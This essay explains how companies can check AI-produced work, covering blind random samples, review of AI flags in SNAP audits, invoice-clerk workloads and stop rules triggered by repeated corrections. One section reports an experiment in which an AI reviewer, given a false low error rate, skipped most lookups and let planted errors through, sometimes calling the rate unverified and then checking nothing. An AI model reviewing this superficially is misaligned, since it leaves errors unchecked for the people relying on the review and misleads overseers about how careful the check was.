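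Random samples find few errors per hour of work. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes an artificial scientific database in which 15% of the records were wrong. Reviewing the most suspicious-looking tenth of the records would find 64% of the errors, while reviewing a random tenth would find 10%. But a check for implausible values caught only 38% of the errors in units of measurement, because the other wrong values looked normal. A company that wants to correct as many errors as possible should start with the suspicious cases, but it still needs a random sample to find the kinds of errors that don't look suspicious.

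### Time per case and errors found later

Software can record how long a clerk spends on each invoice and whether the clerk opened the PDF. Very short times are strong evidence of rubber-stamp review, as with the medical claims at Cigna. Long times are weaker evidence of careful review, since a clerk can leave an invoice on the screen while taking a phone call.

Managers may also mistake careless review for efficiency. Lijo argues that time saved means little without the number of extra errors that get through. If an AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, the saving is worthwhile only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes (18 / 0.03) to deal with.

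Some errors that reviewers miss are discovered later, through a customer complaint or an audit. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies learn from these errors by tracking a random selection of AI-produced work. For each item, the company would record whether and how a person reviewed it, what defects it had, how serious they were, and when someone found them. It could then compare the share of defective work, and the time to discovery, between quick and careful reviews.

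An accounts department could use the same record, but shouldn't treat it as an experiment. If clerks review the riskiest invoices most carefully, careful review may appear to let through more errors. Chan and colleagues also caution that later checks may not catch every kind of error equally well. A fall in the number of errors found later could mean that the clerks have improved or that the auditors have spent less time checking.

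### When the reviewer has the wrong error rate

A company that measures its AI's accuracy only by counting its clerks' corrections will overestimate it. If the company then shares that estimate with the clerks, they may check less.

In October 2026, Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies, and could look up the companies' official filings one line at a time. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Of the 40 briefs, 12 contained one planted wrong figure, a true error rate of 30%. The reviewer checked the same briefs under three conditions.

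| Error rate in the instructions | Average lookups per brief | Briefs that went out with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | about 9 | 0% |
| 3% (false) | 1.85 | 22.5% |
| 3% (false), with advice to treat such claims as unverified | 2.05 | 17.5% |

The reviewer corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error. All 16 errors that got through were in briefs where it never looked up such a line. The advice made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the advice, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

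This behaviour was reasonable given the instructions. A full check took 27 minutes, while at an error rate of 3%, skipping it would lose an expected 18 minutes (3% of 600). But the error rate was wrong, and the advice did not supply a better one.

Lijo tested a single model with explicit prices and planted errors, and says the results don't directly show how people behave. But people in the visual search experiments also looked less carefully when targets were rare, so an error rate based only on corrections can become more misleading each month. Suppose clerks correct 1% of invoices and the company announces that the AI is 99% accurate. If the clerks then relax and correct only 0.5% the next month, the company will announce 99.5%, even if the AI has not improved. Companies should take any error rate they publish from the blind sample.

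### From corrections to a fault

An error rate measures how much is wrong, but it doesn't show which fault to repair. To find that out, a company has to record the reason for every correction in a searchable form.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the US buy food, already does this on a large scale. Every month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information. For each error, the auditors record which part of the case was wrong, such as wages or housing costs, and separately how the error arose. For example, a caseworker may have mistyped a number or ignored something the household reported.

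Keeping the two answers separate also helps with invoices. "Wrong tax" could come from a smudged scan, a new layout or an out-of-date tax rate, and each needs a different fix. Software can fill in the supplier, the invoice layout, the model version and the old and new figures, so the clerk only has to choose a cause.

Next, someone has to group the corrections by supplier, rule and model version. Otherwise, five clerks may each correct one invoice from the same supplier and think the mistake is isolated, when all five mistakes are of the same kind.

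The company also needs to decide how many similar corrections should raise an alarm. Suppose it has 250 suppliers with 40 invoices each per month, and clerks correct 0.5% of invoices for unrelated reasons. If two corrections for one supplier in a month raise an alarm, chance alone will cause about four false alarms a month. Requiring three reduces that to about one every four months.

A threshold of three corrections can still detect a fault that clerks mostly miss. If a fault affects 100 invoices from one large supplier in a month and clerks recognise it in only 5% of them, the chance of at least three corrections that month is 88%. This assumes that recognising the fault on one invoice doesn't affect the chance of recognising it on another. But if no clerk knows what the new layout means, there will be no corrections to group.

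One named person should be responsible for looking for these patterns and have time set aside for it. The TSA had years of threat-image results, but GAO found in 2016 that headquarters had not systematically analysed them for national trends. Local directors used the scores to decide which screeners needed training, but retraining screeners one at a time would not reveal that screeners across the country were missing the same kind of threat. Up to 14% of airports had sent in no results for a year, though GAO has since recorded that gap as fixed.

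The person who finds a pattern also needs a rule that stops the process. For example, three similar corrections could automatically hold all unpaid invoices with that supplier's layout until someone finds the cause. The company should set the threshold in advance, because a manager with payments due will have a reason to wait for one more case. Holding one layout does much less damage than stopping all payments, so people will be less reluctant to do it. The EDPS recommends analysing the root cause after a failure and reviewing the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes.

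### Cases the AI did not flag

Many companies would rather have reviewers focus on what the AI flags. Chohlas-Wood simulated the effects of doing this in SNAP, using real records of past payment errors. From October 2027, states that pay out at least 6% of benefits in error will have to pay part of the programme's cost, so they want to check cases before paying benefits.

He compared three kinds of check. In the first, a statistical model ranks households by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest cases for errors. In the second, an AI compares each household's documents with the caseworker's entries and flags specific discrepancies for a reviewer. In the third, reviewers check the AI's flags first and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions (states plus Washington, DC) that start at or above 6% could get below it.

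| Method | Main assumptions | AI can detect fewer kinds of error | AI can detect more kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ranking alone | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags alone | 19 | 14 | 27 |
| AI flags, then ordinary review of unflagged cases | 26 | 25 | 27 |

With AI flags alone, the result depends heavily on what the AI can detect. An AI that reads the file cannot flag wages from a job the household never mentioned. Ordinary review of the unflagged cases makes up for most of this, so a state could misjudge its AI's abilities and still reach the target. In the median jurisdiction where both methods worked, risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much as combining AI flags with ordinary review.

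The simulation used no real AI. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that reviewers would fix 80% of the real errors flagged. An ordinary search of one part of a case succeeded half the time. He also assumed that these successes were independent. If some errors are hard for both the AI and the reviewers, the second step will catch fewer of them than it did in the simulation. In the combined method, reviewers did not search flagged cases for further errors, so one harmless flag could keep a reviewer from finding a serious mistake elsewhere in the same case.

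### Ten thousand invoices a month

Suppose a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month, and one fault, the misread tax layout, affects 1% of them. Clerks who spend two minutes approving each invoice need 333 hours a month. They have little time to check anything beyond the AI's fields, where the wrong tax looks normal, so they may approve all 100 affected invoices.

Redoing a random sample of 300 invoices from the source records takes 75 hours, at a generous 15 minutes each. If an error affects 1% of invoices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. If the person doing the work recognises the error only 80% of the time, the chance of finding it is 91%. Rarer errors will take longer to find.

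| Share of invoices affected | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | 300 a month for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 16% |

Re-performing 15 invoices each working day is better than re-performing all 300 at the end of the month. With daily checks, reviewers find a fault that affects 1% of invoices after about seven working days on average, when about a third of the month's affected invoices have gone through. One confirmed case is enough to hold invoices with that layout, and reviewers can then use the log to find earlier invoices that need correction.

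The sample leaves 97% of invoices without a human check, so the company also needs protection against a single large loss. It could add limits in code, a monthly bank reconciliation and the stop rule, though none of these would catch everything.

| Layer | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in code on large payments, daily totals and newly changed bank accounts | A forged invoice with new bank details, or a total with an extra zero | The misread tax, and any small overpayment to a familiar account |
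| Bank reconciliation | A payment that left the bank but is not in the ledger | The misread tax, and an invoice that the company both recorded and paid twice |
| Blind re-performance of 300 random invoices | The misread tax, with 95% probability if the person always recognises it | Most one-off errors, since any given invoice has a 3% chance of selection |
| Stop rule on similar corrections | Further cases of a fault that clerks have begun to correct | A fault that nobody has corrected even once |

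Checking the sample takes 258 fewer hours than the two-minute approvals. The company could save all of those hours, but it would do well to use some of them to check first invoices in a new layout, changed bank details, and the largest payments. It can then plant errors to test whether the clerks doing these checks are attentive.

None of the studies described here tested this combination, and the percentages follow from the assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that the person who re-performs an invoice opens every record that matters. If that person works only from the PDF and the purchase order, a discount that appears only in the contract will go unnoticed at every layer in the table, however many invoices the company samples.
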